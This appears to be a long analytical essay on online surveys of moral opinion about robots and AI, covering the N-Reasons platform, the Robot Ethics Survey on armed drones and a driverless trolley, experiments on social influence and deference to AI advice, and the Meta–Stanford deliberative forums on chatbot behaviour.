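Yes wins by three votes to two, and the reasons add up to five votes for five people. But a reason's total may not equal its number of supporters. Three people support Dana's reason and two support Farah's, yet each has two votes, because Eli and Goran split their votes between Dana's reason and another. Under this rule, a reason gets more votes if its supporters don't split theirs.

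In the real survey, one reason received 12.5 votes in a class of 19. The totals for the three answers were also fractional, with 307.7 votes for Yes, 309.8 for Neutral and 216.38 for No. Some participants therefore seem to have divided their vote between reasons for different answers, which an ordinary poll would not have allowed.

### Keeping the list of reasons short

If each of the survey's 826 participants wrote a comment, the last would have 825 to read. One way Danielson dealt with this was to let participants agree with an existing reason instead of writing a new one. Of the reasons participants gave on the train question, only 112 received a vote from anyone other than the person who wrote them.

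The second was to divide participants into groups averaging 53 people and show them only their own group's reasons. A typical participant then saw four to six ranked reasons on a page, rather than the 20 to 40 unordered comments she might otherwise have seen.

Moon and colleagues found that new reasons became rarer as more people joined each group, until nearly everyone was voting for an existing one. They interpret this as a sign that participants considered the list sufficient, though not necessarily complete. Fatigue could produce the same pattern, because selecting a reason is easier than writing one. Good reasons submitted late are also at a disadvantage, since they start at the bottom of the list with a single vote. The figure of 112 excludes every reason that only its author supported, including any that deserved more attention.

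A vote for someone else's reason is also less precise than a reason in one's own words. Moon and colleagues point out that voters may misread what the writer meant. Many reasons also contain more than one idea. One of the most popular reasons against autonomous weapons was that a human should make the final decision to kill, and that this human can be held responsible. The researchers counted a vote for it as support for both ideas, so a participant who agreed with only the first had to endorse both or write her own version.

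Dividing participants into separate groups means they don't see good reasons given in other groups, but it lets researchers run the same discussion several times. If only one group settles on a reason, that may be because the first people to join happened to favor it. This explanation is much less likely if three separate groups settle on the same reason.

### Lethal aircraft

Moon and colleagues used three such groups to study military robots. They recruited about 300 people through robotics mailing lists, blogs, Facebook groups and their other surveys. One group was for experts, one was for a mix of experts and lay people, and one was mostly for lay people. They first asked whether the Predator, a remote-controlled aircraft, should carry lethal weapons in combat, and then whether anyone should develop a fully autonomous, lethally armed Predator.

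| | Yes | Neutral | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm the remote-controlled aircraft | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Develop the autonomous armed aircraft | 9% | 10% | 81% |

The reasons participants gave suggest that the lack of a human operator affected their votes on the autonomous aircraft, as well as any doubts about its usefulness or safety. An opinion poll that recorded only the votes in this table would have missed this. Among those who would arm the remote-controlled aircraft, the most common reason was that a human operator still made the key decisions. The autonomous aircraft would keep soldiers just as safe, but that argument now persuaded very few people. The reasons for voting against it included the problem of who would be responsible for its mistakes (32% of votes against), the belief that humans should always make decisions about life and death (25%), and doubt that the technology would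 work well enough (28%).

All three groups ranked human control or responsibility first among their reasons against autonomous weapons, and in each group half the members or slightly more supported the top reason. No group could see another's reasons, so the agreement seems to reflect how these participants thought about the question. They were not a cross-section of the public, though, because the team had sought people interested in robotics. The drop from 35% to 9% also may not be due to autonomy alone, since everyone answered the questions in the same order and the wording changed from arming an aircraft to developing one.

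So few people favoured the autonomous aircraft that reasons with almost no support could rank highly. In the mixed group, the reason that the aircraft would be a critical step towards overthrowing the humans tied for second place on the Yes side with two votes.

### Participants who refused the train dilemma

On the driverless train question, 37% of the votes were Yes. Danielson contrasts this with a 2007 study by the moral psychologist John Mikhail, in which 90% of the sample approved of a human bystander diverting the trolley. Even without the Neutral votes, only 59% of the votes on the driverless train were Yes.

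The two surveys differed in more than who controls the train, so comparing their results is not enough to conclude that people don't want machines to sacrifice one person for five. The standard human version is about whether diverting the trolley is permissible, while the robot question is about whether the train should be diverted. A person can easily think an act is permissible without thinking it ought to happen. N-Reasons participants also had a Neutral option and could read what others had said.

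In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, Malle and Scheutz gave people a dilemma in which either a robot or a human could let four people die or sacrifice one to save them. People blamed the robot more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed the human more for acting. If anything, they seem to expect more intervention from a machine than from a human.

The reasons on N-Reasons explain much of the gap, because they show that many participants were not answering the question Danielson thought he had asked. The table paraphrases six popular reasons and gives the votes each received in its own group.

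| Answer | Reason | Votes in its group |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | If deaths are unavoidable, there should be as few as possible | 27 of 31 |
| Yes | Everyone on the tracks was foolish and nobody is innocent, so minimise the loss | 27.8 of 66 |
| Neutral | The robot should stop the train, and the people running this facility are the real problem | 18.4 of 22 |
| No | A rule like this puts public safety above individual rights | 11 of 22 |
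| No | A competent engineer would have made sure that the train could stop | 30 of 118 |
| No | The five deserved to die for walking on the track, and the one man is innocent | 33.8 of 90 |

Because each group saw a different list, these figures cannot show which reason was most popular overall, but they do show that people who gave the same answer often disagreed about the ethics. The three reasons for No have almost nothing in common. Suppose the five people were passengers who had fled a burning carriage and had no other way out. The participant who cares about individual rights would presumably still say No. The one who thinks the five deserved to die would have to reconsider and might well switch to Yes. In either case, the one who wants better brakes has not said what the train should do if it can't stop.

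The votes were 37% Yes, 37% Neutral and 26% No. Many of the Neutral votes and some of the No votes were protests against the question. A railway that saw only the counts might wrongly conclude that the public was split between saving the greater number and respecting rights, with a large undecided group in the middle. The Neutral option did not cause the protests, since some participants who voted No also denied the dilemma.

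Danielson calls such answers wishful thinking, because a heavy train at high speed cannot simply stop. He is right about the hypothetical case, but "design it so that it can stop" is sensible advice to a railway, and the engineers who gave it may have understood the practical question better than the survey's designers did. His team at first played down the train question because of these answers, and only later treated the answers as a finding.

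The same thing happened when the agent was human. In 2011 Erik Thulin, a student in Danielson's group, put the standard bystander version on N-Reasons and hired 73 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Of these, 36 chose the same reason for voting "Strong yes", which was that the bystander could throw the switch and also shout a warning to the one person on the side track, so nobody would have to die. A researcher who counted these 36 people as willing to sacrifice one life for five would have been wrong about almost half the sample.

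### Blaming the victims

Thulin's participants denied the dilemma but did not blame the people on the tracks. Danielson therefore suggests that blaming the victims is related to the machine. When no human is driving, people may look for another human to hold responsible, and the people on the tracks are the only humans in the scenario.

The evidence for this is thin, as he acknowledges. It comes from comparing two different surveys, both of which used convenience samples. The Mechanical Turk workers had been answering other questions from experimental philosophy, while the Robot Ethics participants had just considered armed aircraft and care robots. Thulin's 73 participants also formed a single group. Once half of them had backed the reason about shouting a warning, a victim-blaming reason may have been unable to attract support, or nobody may have thought of one.

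A further experiment shows how much can depend on the group. When Danielson presented his results at a conference, software engineers in the audience suggested adding an engineer to the story as a more suitable person to blame. He instead wrote a new question about who is responsible when a driverless car accidentally kills someone. Ninety-two students in five university classes answered it, with each class as its own group. The leading reasons in four of the classes were very different:

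| Class | Answer | Leading reason | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | The parent should have been watching, unless the child or the carmaker was at fault | 21 of 21 |
| B | Yes | Only the parents or guardians are responsible | 16 of 20 |
| C | No | Nobody could have prevented it, human or AI | 14 of 20 |
| D | Neutral | The question is too general, and seems to be about insurance | 11 of 20 |

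If Danielson had surveyed only class A, he could have reported that students unanimously hold a human responsible. Class C would have given nearly the opposite result, though its students attended the same university and answered the same question. Differences between the courses may explain some of the variation, but Danielson thinks that small groups can converge on one reason without proposing any alternatives. Later participants see what earlier ones chose, so 21 votes for one reason are much weaker evidence than 21 people reaching the same view separately.

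Over the five classes, Yes received 38 of the 92 votes, No received 29.5 and Neutral 24.5, which doesn't support Danielson's claim that most participants found some human to blame. The question also mentioned responsibility, which invited people to assign it.

It is also doubtful that blame moves away from the machine, as his word "shifting" implies. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado found in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021) that people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers across a range of situations. Someone can blame both the machine and the pedestrian. N-Reasons participants did not rate the machine's share of the blame, so their reasons cannot show whether it fell.

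In several groups, 38% to 46% of the votes backed a reason that blamed the people an automated train was about to kill. Danielson takes this as a warning to writers who hope to prevent autonomous weapons from being built by arguing that a human must always be responsible for a lethal decision. He fears that if the weapons are built anyway, people who have absorbed this principle may hold whichever human is nearest responsible. The worry is reasonable, but the survey did not test whether the participants who blamed the victims were the same ones who had insisted on human responsibility for weapons.

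### Agreement between people and coherence of beliefs

Danielson says that N-Reasons aims for reflective equilibrium, and describes this as an ideal in which each participant chooses her response in light of all the other participants' choices and reasons. Rawls uses the term for a fit between judgements about cases and general principles, whereas Danielson uses it for a fit between different people's choices.

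His version resembles an equilibrium in game theory, where nobody wants to change their choice once they know what everyone else has chosen. One can write the condition as

*cᵢ* = *fᵢ*(the choices and reasons of everyone else), for every participant *i*

where *cᵢ* is the participant's actual choice and *fᵢ* gives the choice she would make after seeing what the others chose and why. To reach this state, all participants must be able to see each other's reasons, and must be able to revise their answers until nobody wants to make another change.

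On N-Reasons, participants answer in sequence, so each can see only the reasons given by earlier participants. In a group of 53, participants can see an average of 26 of the other 52 people's choices, and only the last can respond to everyone. Suppose Dana, who answered first, would have changed her mind if she had read Farah's point about the innocent man on the siding. Her vote for Yes still counts in the total. Danielson acknowledges that the platform is a feasible approximation to his ideal, but it isn't a very close one for the early participants.

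The results also cannot show how many people changed their minds. In *NERD and Norms*, Danielson, Mesoudi and Stanev (2008) wanted their platform to explore, among other things, how people revise their beliefs and choices. Yet NERD participants could not return to earlier questions, and Danielson's 2015 description of N-Reasons includes no step for reconsidering an answer. In a conference abstract, *Experimental Platform for Improving Virtual and Face-to-Face Ethical Decision-Making* (2012), he proposed comparing people's decisions and reasons before and after they take part. Without a first answer to compare, a researcher cannot tell whether a participant who selected a popular reason found it persuasive, already agreed with it, or wanted to finish quickly.

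Even a perfect equilibrium between people might not be much evidence of what is right. If all 53 members of a group followed the majority, a unanimous Yes and a unanimous No would both be stable, and which one they reached would depend on who answered first.

To make her beliefs coherent, each participant would have to test a principle against her own judgements about several cases, as the woman at the footbridge did. She could do that without seeing anyone else's vote. Wide reflective equilibrium requires more. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls says it involves considering all the descriptions to which she might plausibly conform her judgements, together with the relevant philosophical arguments. A page with half a dozen reasons can be a start, but the students in class A finished with no votes for any rival reason.

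In the mostly lay group of the Robot Ethics Survey, 54 of 99 people supported the reason that a human should always make the decision if life is at stake. Five questions later, the same people considered whether a robot should turn a train to save lives. Anyone who had endorsed that principle and now wanted the robot to decide could resolve the conflict by withdrawing her answer about the train, giving up the principle, or restricting it to war. The platform could have displayed her earlier reason next to the train question and asked which she wanted to change. But each question had its own list of reasons, so the inconsistency could go unnoticed.

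The victim-blaming answers show why the difference matters. Participants chose them after having the chance to see other people's reasons, and they were very popular in some groups. If the standard is choosing in light of others' choices and reasons, these answers have as good a claim to normative support as any other on the site. But Danielson says their popularity gives no such support to blaming the victims, which he finds obviously unattractive. He is surely right, but he bases this on his own ethical judgement, not on the votes.

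## How seeing other people's answers changes moral judgements

N-Reasons shows participants other people's reasons and votes together, so Danielson couldn't tell which of the two led all 21 students in one class to blame a human for a driverless car's accident. Experiments that vary what participants see can separate the two effects.

### Counts, reasons and identities

Suppose a survey asks whether a chatbot should alert a teenager's parents when she tells it in confidence that she is in danger. Before Maya answers, the survey might show her that 70 of the last 100 participants said yes. It might also show her someone's reason for saying no, which is that the danger sometimes comes from a parent, or tell her that the person who gave that reason is a school counsellor.

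The counsellor's reason may be a consideration that Maya had missed, and she can assess it without knowing who wrote it or how many people agree. Knowing who wrote it helps Maya judge claims she can't check herself, such as how often parents are the danger. It can also correct a mistaken guess about other people. Non-claimants overestimated how willing welfare claimants were to use AI, so they would learn something from knowing that an objection came from a claimant. But Maya might also agree with the counsellor out of respect for the profession, without considering the reason itself.

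The number of people who gave each answer can be evidence about which answer is right, even though a count contains no argument. Suppose that a question has a right answer, that each person finds it 60% of the time, and that yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand. Each independent yes multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each independent no divides them by 1.5. If seven people say yes and three say no, the odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. If one person says yes and nine others copy her, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, even though the vote is unanimous. The count alone does not show how many people answered independently. It is also misleading if most people share a prejudice, because the 60% assumption is then false.

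Maya may also go along with the majority because she dislikes standing out. Psychologists call this normative influence and distinguish it from informational influence, where people treat others' answers as evidence.

An experimenter can tell learning from conformity by changing one thing at a time. If Maya is more likely to accept the same reason when it has 50 votes than when it has five, she is responding to the votes. If she agrees aloud but writes something else on a private form, she was probably avoiding disapproval. If she has learned from the point about parents, she should be able, without seeing any votes, to apply it to a new case, such as whether a chatbot should report a wife's messages about her violent husband to the owner of the family account. This last test is probably the best test of learning, but the experiments on moral judgement discussed here did not include it.

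### Votes with and without reasons

In an online experiment at Duke University, 592 American workers on Mechanical Turk each read a story about either a family that eats its dead pet dog or people on a sinking lifeboat who sacrifice an injured, overweight passenger. Participants rated the act from 0 (completely acceptable) to 10 (completely condemnable). Before rating it, some read that 58 earlier participants (65 for the lifeboat story) had rated it condemnable, others read that the same number had rated it acceptable, and the rest saw no count.

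People who read that others condemned eating the dog rated it 7.09 on average, compared with 5.80 for those who read that others accepted it. For the lifeboat, the averages were 6.08 and 4.82. These effects are moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. Participants were randomly assigned a message, so the messages must have caused the differences. Because the responses were anonymous and there was nobody to please, the researchers think participants treated the count as evidence on a hard question. The count was poor evidence, because participants were not told whether the 58 were out of 60 people or 1,000.

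A second experiment, with 1,002 people, added a comment to the count. Some participants saw an emotional comment, such as one saying that the barbaric passengers had committed a horrible murder. Others saw an argument, such as that nobody has the right to choose who gets thrown off. The table shows how many points the average rating moved towards the reported view, compared with people who saw neither a count nor a comment.

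| What participants saw | Dog | Lifeboat |
|---|---|---|
| Count only (first experiment) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Count and emotional comment | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Count and argument | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The researchers had expected emotion to work better. Their result is encouraging for platforms that display reasons, but each condition used only one comment, so the result may depend on the wording of those comments. The first row also comes from a separate experiment with different counts. Someone who moved further after reading an argument may have accepted it, or only concluded that the people who agreed with it were sensible.

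### How a ranking can record the order of arrival

A small influence on one person can grow if the next person sees the result. Suppose, for example, that two equally good reasons, A and B, start with one vote each. Each newcomer votes for one of them, choosing A with a probability equal to its current share of the votes. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after a version in which someone draws a coloured ball from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour.

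The first newcomer picks A with probability 1/2. If she does, A has two of the three votes, so the second newcomer picks A with probability 2/3. The chance that both pick A is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, the chance that both pick B is also 1/3, so the chance that they split their votes is the remaining 1/3.

The same pattern holds for any number of newcomers. If *k* out of *n* newcomers pick A, the probability of any particular order of picks is

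*k*! (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

There are *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives

Pr(*k* of *n* newcomers pick A) = 1 / (*n* + 1)

A is equally likely to get any number of votes from 0 to *n*. As more people vote, A's share settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

There is thus a 50% chance that one of two equally good reasons ends up with at least three-quarters of the votes. If 100 people each tossed a coin instead, the chance of such a lopsided result would be less than one in a million. The reason the first newcomer picks has a 75% chance of finishing ahead. Recruiting more people doesn't solve the problem, because the share becomes steadier but not more accurate.

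Real participants don't all copy, so suppose that each newcomer follows the votes half the time and otherwise tosses a coin. A's final share then has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points in a group of 53, the average size in Danielson's robot survey. The standard deviation would be 7 points if nobody copied and 28 if everybody did. With partial copying, the share eventually returns to 50%, but that takes far more than 53 people.

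The model leaves out a lot, including that N-Reasons participants can write new reasons and that some reasons are better than others. It shows that a large and stable lead is weak evidence of merit when people can see the votes, but it doesn't prove that the site's rankings are arbitrary.

### Running the same vote eight times

Testing this with real people requires several groups that start from the same point and never see each other's choices. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, created such groups on a music website. The 14,341 participants, mostly Americans recruited through a site for teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. In each of two experiments, about 1,400 people chose without information about others. The rest joined one of eight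 "worlds" of about 700 people and could see how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song.

In every world, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than they were among people who chose alone. The popular songs also differed from world to world, more than they did between random halves of the independent group. Quality, measured by popularity among independent listeners, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible.

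The first experiment showed the songs in random order with their download counts. The second ranked them by downloads, and both effects became stronger. This suggests that ranking adds to the influence of a count. But the second experiment also changed the page layout and recruited differently, which raised the share of women from 36% to 74%, and these changes may have contributed to the stronger effects.

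A related experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed participants the reverse of the songs' true popularity. Among 12,207 participants, the false popularity of most songs became real over time.

These effects on musical taste may be larger than the effects on a moral survey, because someone with firm views about killing may ignore a count of other people's choices, even if a similar count would sway her choice of song. But a participant who has already decided to vote No, and is choosing between two plausible reasons, has less at stake and may be about as open to influence as the music listeners were.

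### Talking to two strangers

In a conversation, people can also respond to each other's doubts. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, studied very short conversations in two live crowds of 3,288 and 582 people. Participants heard four moral scenarios, including one about abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy. They privately rated how acceptable each act was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were. Then, in groups of three, they discussed each case for up to two minutes and wrote down a shared rating if they could agree on one. Finally, they rated the cases privately again.

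Groups' average ratings did not shift consistently in one direction after discussion. They became more extreme in 41.1% of discussions and less extreme in 42.5%. The shifts towards the middle were somewhat larger, at 1.49 points compared with 1.11.

Groups agreed more often when the person with the middle rating was confident and the others were not. That person's opinion also counted most towards the shared rating. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays" and think they mediate between the extremes. But the middle person isn't always a moderate. In a group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10, the average is 6.3 but the middle rating is 9, so a group that follows its middle member becomes more extreme.

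People who rate something twice may change their answers without any discussion, and extreme ratings tend to become more moderate the second time. Navajas and colleagues therefore had 98 other people rate the cases twice alone, and sorted them into imaginary groups of three. In these groups, the first rating of the person at one extreme did not predict the second rating of the person at the other. It did in real groups that reached agreement, but not in those that failed to. The people who agreed had therefore influenced each other, perhaps through argument or just through a willingness to compromise on a task that required a single number. The influence of confident moderates doesn't make them right, since a confident moderate on slavery in 1850 would have been a bad guide.

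Hüning, Mechtenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Public Perception on Authority, Transparency, and Bias of AI in Courts*, applied a similar design to a decision about AI. Their 2,864 British participants read about software that helps judges decide on early release by predicting whether prisoners will reoffend. Each rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that criminal courts should use it. They then spent seven minutes in an anonymous text chat with two randomly chosen people who had read the same description, and could then change their answer.

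Of the 2,687 people who chatted, only 525 (20%) changed their answer. Hüning and colleagues report that average support fell from 3.42 to 2.89 after the chat, but the 2.89 covers only those 525 people, so the reported drop greatly overstates the effect on the whole sample. The 3.42 is presumably the same group's earlier average, since the full sample averaged 3.24 before the chat. If so, support fell by 0.53 points among those who changed their answer and by about 0.1 among everyone who chatted.

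Nobody reconsidered the question without chatting, so the chat may not have caused even this small fall. The random choice of partners provides better evidence.

| Chat partners' views before the chat | Average change in support |
|---|---|
| Both in favour | −0.01 |
| One in favour, one unsure | −0.04 |
| Balanced | −0.14 |
| One against, one unsure | −0.23 |
| Both against | −0.32 |

Neighbouring rows do not differ significantly, but the overall trend is significant. Participants were matched at random, so the trend must be due to their partners. Hüning and colleagues conclude that pessimists were more persuasive than optimists, since meeting two opponents lowered support and meeting two supporters did not raise it. But both may have been equally persuasive. If support would have fallen by about 0.16 points whenever people answered a second time, then relative to that fall, two supporters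 raised it by 0.15 and two opponents lowered it by 0.16. A group that answered twice without chatting would have shown whether support falls anyway.

The chat logs provide limited evidence on why people changed their judgements. Hüning and colleagues scored each person's messages by how closely the wording resembled what participants had written about the software's good or bad effects. The score accounted for only about 7% of the partners' influence, and the emotional tone of the messages had no detectable effect. Either the score misses most of what makes an argument persuasive, or participants responded mainly to which side their partners were on.

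### Opinions from machines

The other opinion may also come from an AI system. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which actors unanimously gave a wrong answer before the real participant spoke. The study, by a laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas. In 12 of them, three of the four groups heard answers that went against common moral opinion. One group heard these from six actors on a video call, another from a synthetic voice that supposedly belonged to an AI system, and a third from the same voice with a sentence or two of justification. The control group heard no answers.

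On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, the averages were 1.12 for the human majority, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without them. The gap between the two AI groups is large, at 0.8 standard deviations. The human majority and the AI with reasons did not differ significantly, but with only about 40 people in each group, this doesn't show that they were equally influential. The index is also puzzling because Venerina and colleagues describe it as distance from baseline answers derived from the control group, who heard nothing, so a low score would normally be a sign of independence.

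Participants also wrote each answer on an individual form after saying it aloud. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without. This is strong evidence that people were agreeing with the actors aloud without being convinced. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons did change people's minds. That may be right, but a low mismatch is not enough to show persuasion, because the mismatch was smallest in the group that the AI influenced least. The actors also gave no reasons, so the study can't show whether people with good arguments would have had a more lasting effect.

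Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that reasons mattered much less. Their three experiments at the University of Kent used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 as promised or to a stranger for $300. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

In the first experiment, 189 people read advice written by the language model GPT-4o. Some thought it came from ChatGPT and others from a philosopher with a PhD. Selfish advice led to answers about 13 points more selfish than altruistic advice did. The supposed author made no significant difference, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

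In the second, 490 people first asked an AI adviser about other problems. For half of them, the researchers had secretly instructed the adviser to be useless, and it told one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance. This half rated the adviser as much less trustworthy, but when it later gave sensible-sounding advice on the laptop or a used car, they followed it about as much as the other half did.

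The third experiment gave 663 people selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated. The advice without reasons just restated the dilemma after the recommendation. This advice moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness, and adding good reasons did not work significantly better. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice unless something in it is obviously wrong. They also cite Krügel and colleagues, who similarly found that adding a short justification did not make advice on a sacrificial dilemma more persuasive.

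Deference is one possible explanation, but participants may also have seen the reason for the advice themselves. Even when the advice came without reasons, they could read that the stranger would pay $300 and the uncle $200. This may also explain the difference from the Russian experiment, where the AI recommended answers that most people would reject, so its advice needed more justification. Still, the results give reason to worry that labels won't protect participants. Labelling machine-written comments is honest, but the comments may be just as persuasive with the label.

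### Reducing the influence

Designers of surveys have several ways to limit social influence or at least measure it, and each has a cost.

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private first answer | Records an independent view | Takes time, and may make people reluctant to change |
| Counts hidden until later | Stops early votes from attracting more votes | Removes a quick way to find widely shared reasons |
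| Random order | Gives late reasons a fair chance | Readers may miss the best reasons in a long list |
| Parallel groups | Shows which results recur | Needs many participants, who miss reasons from other groups |
| Equal space for minority reasons | Keeps unpopular considerations visible | Can make a fringe view look common |
| Second answer after reading | Shows who changed | Needs a comparison group that answers twice without reading |

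Asking people to answer privately before they see other people's answers probably brings the most benefit for the effort. It would let Danielson see how many of the 21 students would have blamed a human without seeing their classmates' votes. The main risk is that people then defend their first answer. A survey can check for this by letting a few randomly chosen participants read other people's reasons before giving any answer.

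A second answer is hard to interpret without a comparison group. If 20% of participants change their answer after reading other people's reasons, and 8% of a comparison group change theirs after a break of the same length, reading the reasons accounts for about 12 percentage points. It also matters that participants give their second answer in private. In another experiment, groups of four or five people judged dilemmas face to face and were more willing to accept harm for the greater good than the same people were in private, both before and afterwards. Recording only the group's verdict would have misrepresented the views that members held after the discussion.

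Parallel groups are the most direct test of whether a ranking depends on who arrived first, but they require many participants. Each music experiment needed about 5,700 people for its eight groups. Moral surveys have fewer reasons to rank than the music site had songs, so they could use smaller groups, as Moon and colleagues did with three of about 100 people each. Three groups can show that a result recurs, but they are too few to estimate how often it would not.

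Random order and equal space have greater drawbacks when there are more reasons. A participant can read six reasons in any order, but 112 are too many, so someone has to write a rule for selecting which ones she sees. That person gains some of the influence that the early voters had. Equal space would also have given the argument that armed aircraft are a step towards overthrowing humanity, which had two votes, as much room as reasons that half the group supported.

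A single survey could combine most of these remedies. Participants would answer privately, read reasons in random order without counts, answer again, and then see the counts and answer a third time. Researchers could estimate the effect of each step by adding comparison groups that skip the reading or the counts. The survey would be longer, though, and more people would abandon it. Only 65% of the people Hüning and colleagues recruited completed the experiment, which took a median of 17 minutes. In addition, 177 participants never chatted because the software could not find them partners in time.

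## Structured online discussion with human or AI moderators

Maya, who was deciding whether a chatbot should alert a teenager's parents, could read the school counsellor's reason for saying no, but she could not ask him how often the danger comes from a parent or what he would want the chatbot to do instead. In a discussion, she can ask him, and he can question her in return. The organisers can also give her background reading, bring in experts to answer her group's questions, and let her spend a weekend on the problem instead of ten minutes.

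Reading can correct a mistake about what chatbots do with messages, and another participant can describe a family unlike Maya's. With more time, she may notice that she wants chatbots both to keep secrets and to call for help. The drawbacks are that far fewer people will take part and that the organisers choose the reading, the experts and the agenda.

### How an online deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll puts a structured discussion between two rounds of the same survey. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which the political scientist James Fishkin directs, ran one in October 2023 with Meta, the company that owns Facebook, on how AI chatbots should treat their users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the steps:

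1. YouGov surveyed about 16,300 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and asked whether they would like to join online discussions. About a third (5,476) said yes.
2. The organisers invited 3,974 of these volunteers and kept the other 1,502 as a control group.
3. Participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against a series of proposals. An advisory committee had vetted the materials.
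4. Over a weekend, 1,545 people met by video in small groups. Software managed the speaking queue, nudged people who had not spoken, intervened when someone was uncivil and moved the group through the agenda.
5. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of competing experts, who answered them in plenary sessions between the group discussions.
6. The participants and 1,108 members of the control group took the survey again.

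Ideally, a deliberative poll starts with a random sample of the population, but YouGov's panels consist of people who have signed up to take surveys. Fewer than one in ten of those who took the first survey went on to the forum. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by traits such as age, gender and education, and say that they apply to each country's general population, which seems too confident. About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Although weighting can correct for a shortage of young men, it can't correct for an excess of people curious enough about chatbots to spend a weekend discussing them.

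### Subtracting the control group's change

The control group shows how much answers change without any discussion. Chang and colleagues subtract its change from the participants' change, a method that statisticians call difference in differences:

effect of the forum = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

The table applies this to a proposal that chatbots should use people's past conversations to offer the best user experience, even without telling them. Higher numbers mean more support.

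| Country | Participants | Controls | Effect of the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | 4.43 → 3.98 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | 5.04 → 4.34 | 5.07 → 4.85 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |

Support among American participants fell by almost a full point, but it also fell by 0.37 among controls, so the forum accounts for only about 0.6 of the drop. In Germany, support fell by 0.91, but the control group moved half as far without any discussion. Brazilian participants ended up 1.83 points below the controls, but more than a third of that gap was already present in the first survey, before the forum began.

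The calculation assumes that, without the discussions, participants would have changed as much as the controls did. This is plausible because both groups had volunteered for the discussions. But only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, whereas 74% of the control group completed the second survey, so the participants may have been unusually keen and perhaps more willing to change their minds.

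Chang and colleagues publish this comparison for 36 proposals in four countries, and the effect is statistically significant in 30 of the 144 cases. If the forum had changed nothing, about seven would have passed the same test by chance. The forum therefore changed some opinions, but most averages moved too little to distinguish from the control group's. Chang and colleagues point out that opinions people still hold after hearing the counter-arguments are also worth knowing about. But a stable average doesn't show that individuals kept their views, since equal numbers may have moved in opposite directions.

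The organisers also can't tell from the control group which part of the forum changed participants' views. A participant who turned against the secret use of her conversations may have been persuaded by another member, an expert or the briefing. To find out what the discussion added, the organisers would need a third group that received the briefing but never met.

### What the participants concluded

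Participants cared a great deal about whether users know what is happening. Before the forum, 44% of the American participants favoured using past conversations without telling the user and 36% opposed it. Afterwards, 34% favoured it and 52% opposed it. Meta would have got nearly the opposite advice from an ordinary poll. American support for a proposal in which users would know, and could see and delete their chat history, rose from 67% to 78%.

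The same condition strongly affected participants' views on whether chatbots should seem as human as possible. In each country, at least 64% opposed this if the user did not know, and a majority supported it if the user did. Participants also became more willing to give an opinion. For example, the share of German participants who had no answer on whether chatbots built for amusement should be unpredictable and edgy fell from 19% to 5%.

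The wording probably helped some proposals. The phrase "To offer the best user experience" gives a benefit of using old conversations but no drawback, although participants did see arguments on both sides before they answered again. The agenda also concerned how chatbots should engage with users, so a participant who thought that Meta should not offer companion chatbots at all could vote against particular features, but those votes would not express the broader objection.

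More discussion did not always make the answers more consistent. After the forum, 77.8% of German participants wanted developers to train chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance. Yet 37.2% also thought that informed users should be able to use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of them must have supported both. This minimum was about 3% before the forum, and it rose in the other three countries too.

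Someone could reconcile the two proposals, for instance by wanting chatbots to avoid romance unless an adult user turns it on, but the survey did not ask people who supported both how the proposals fit together. The judgements are considered in that people had information and time, but reflective equilibrium also requires judgements to cohere, and nobody had to make them do so.

### Later forums

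Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports a sample of 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from Stanford CDDRL, the lab's parent centre, the most consistent finding is again that participants wanted consent and control. They preferred to make active choices about what an agent remembers, rather than have its memory on by default or be asked only once.

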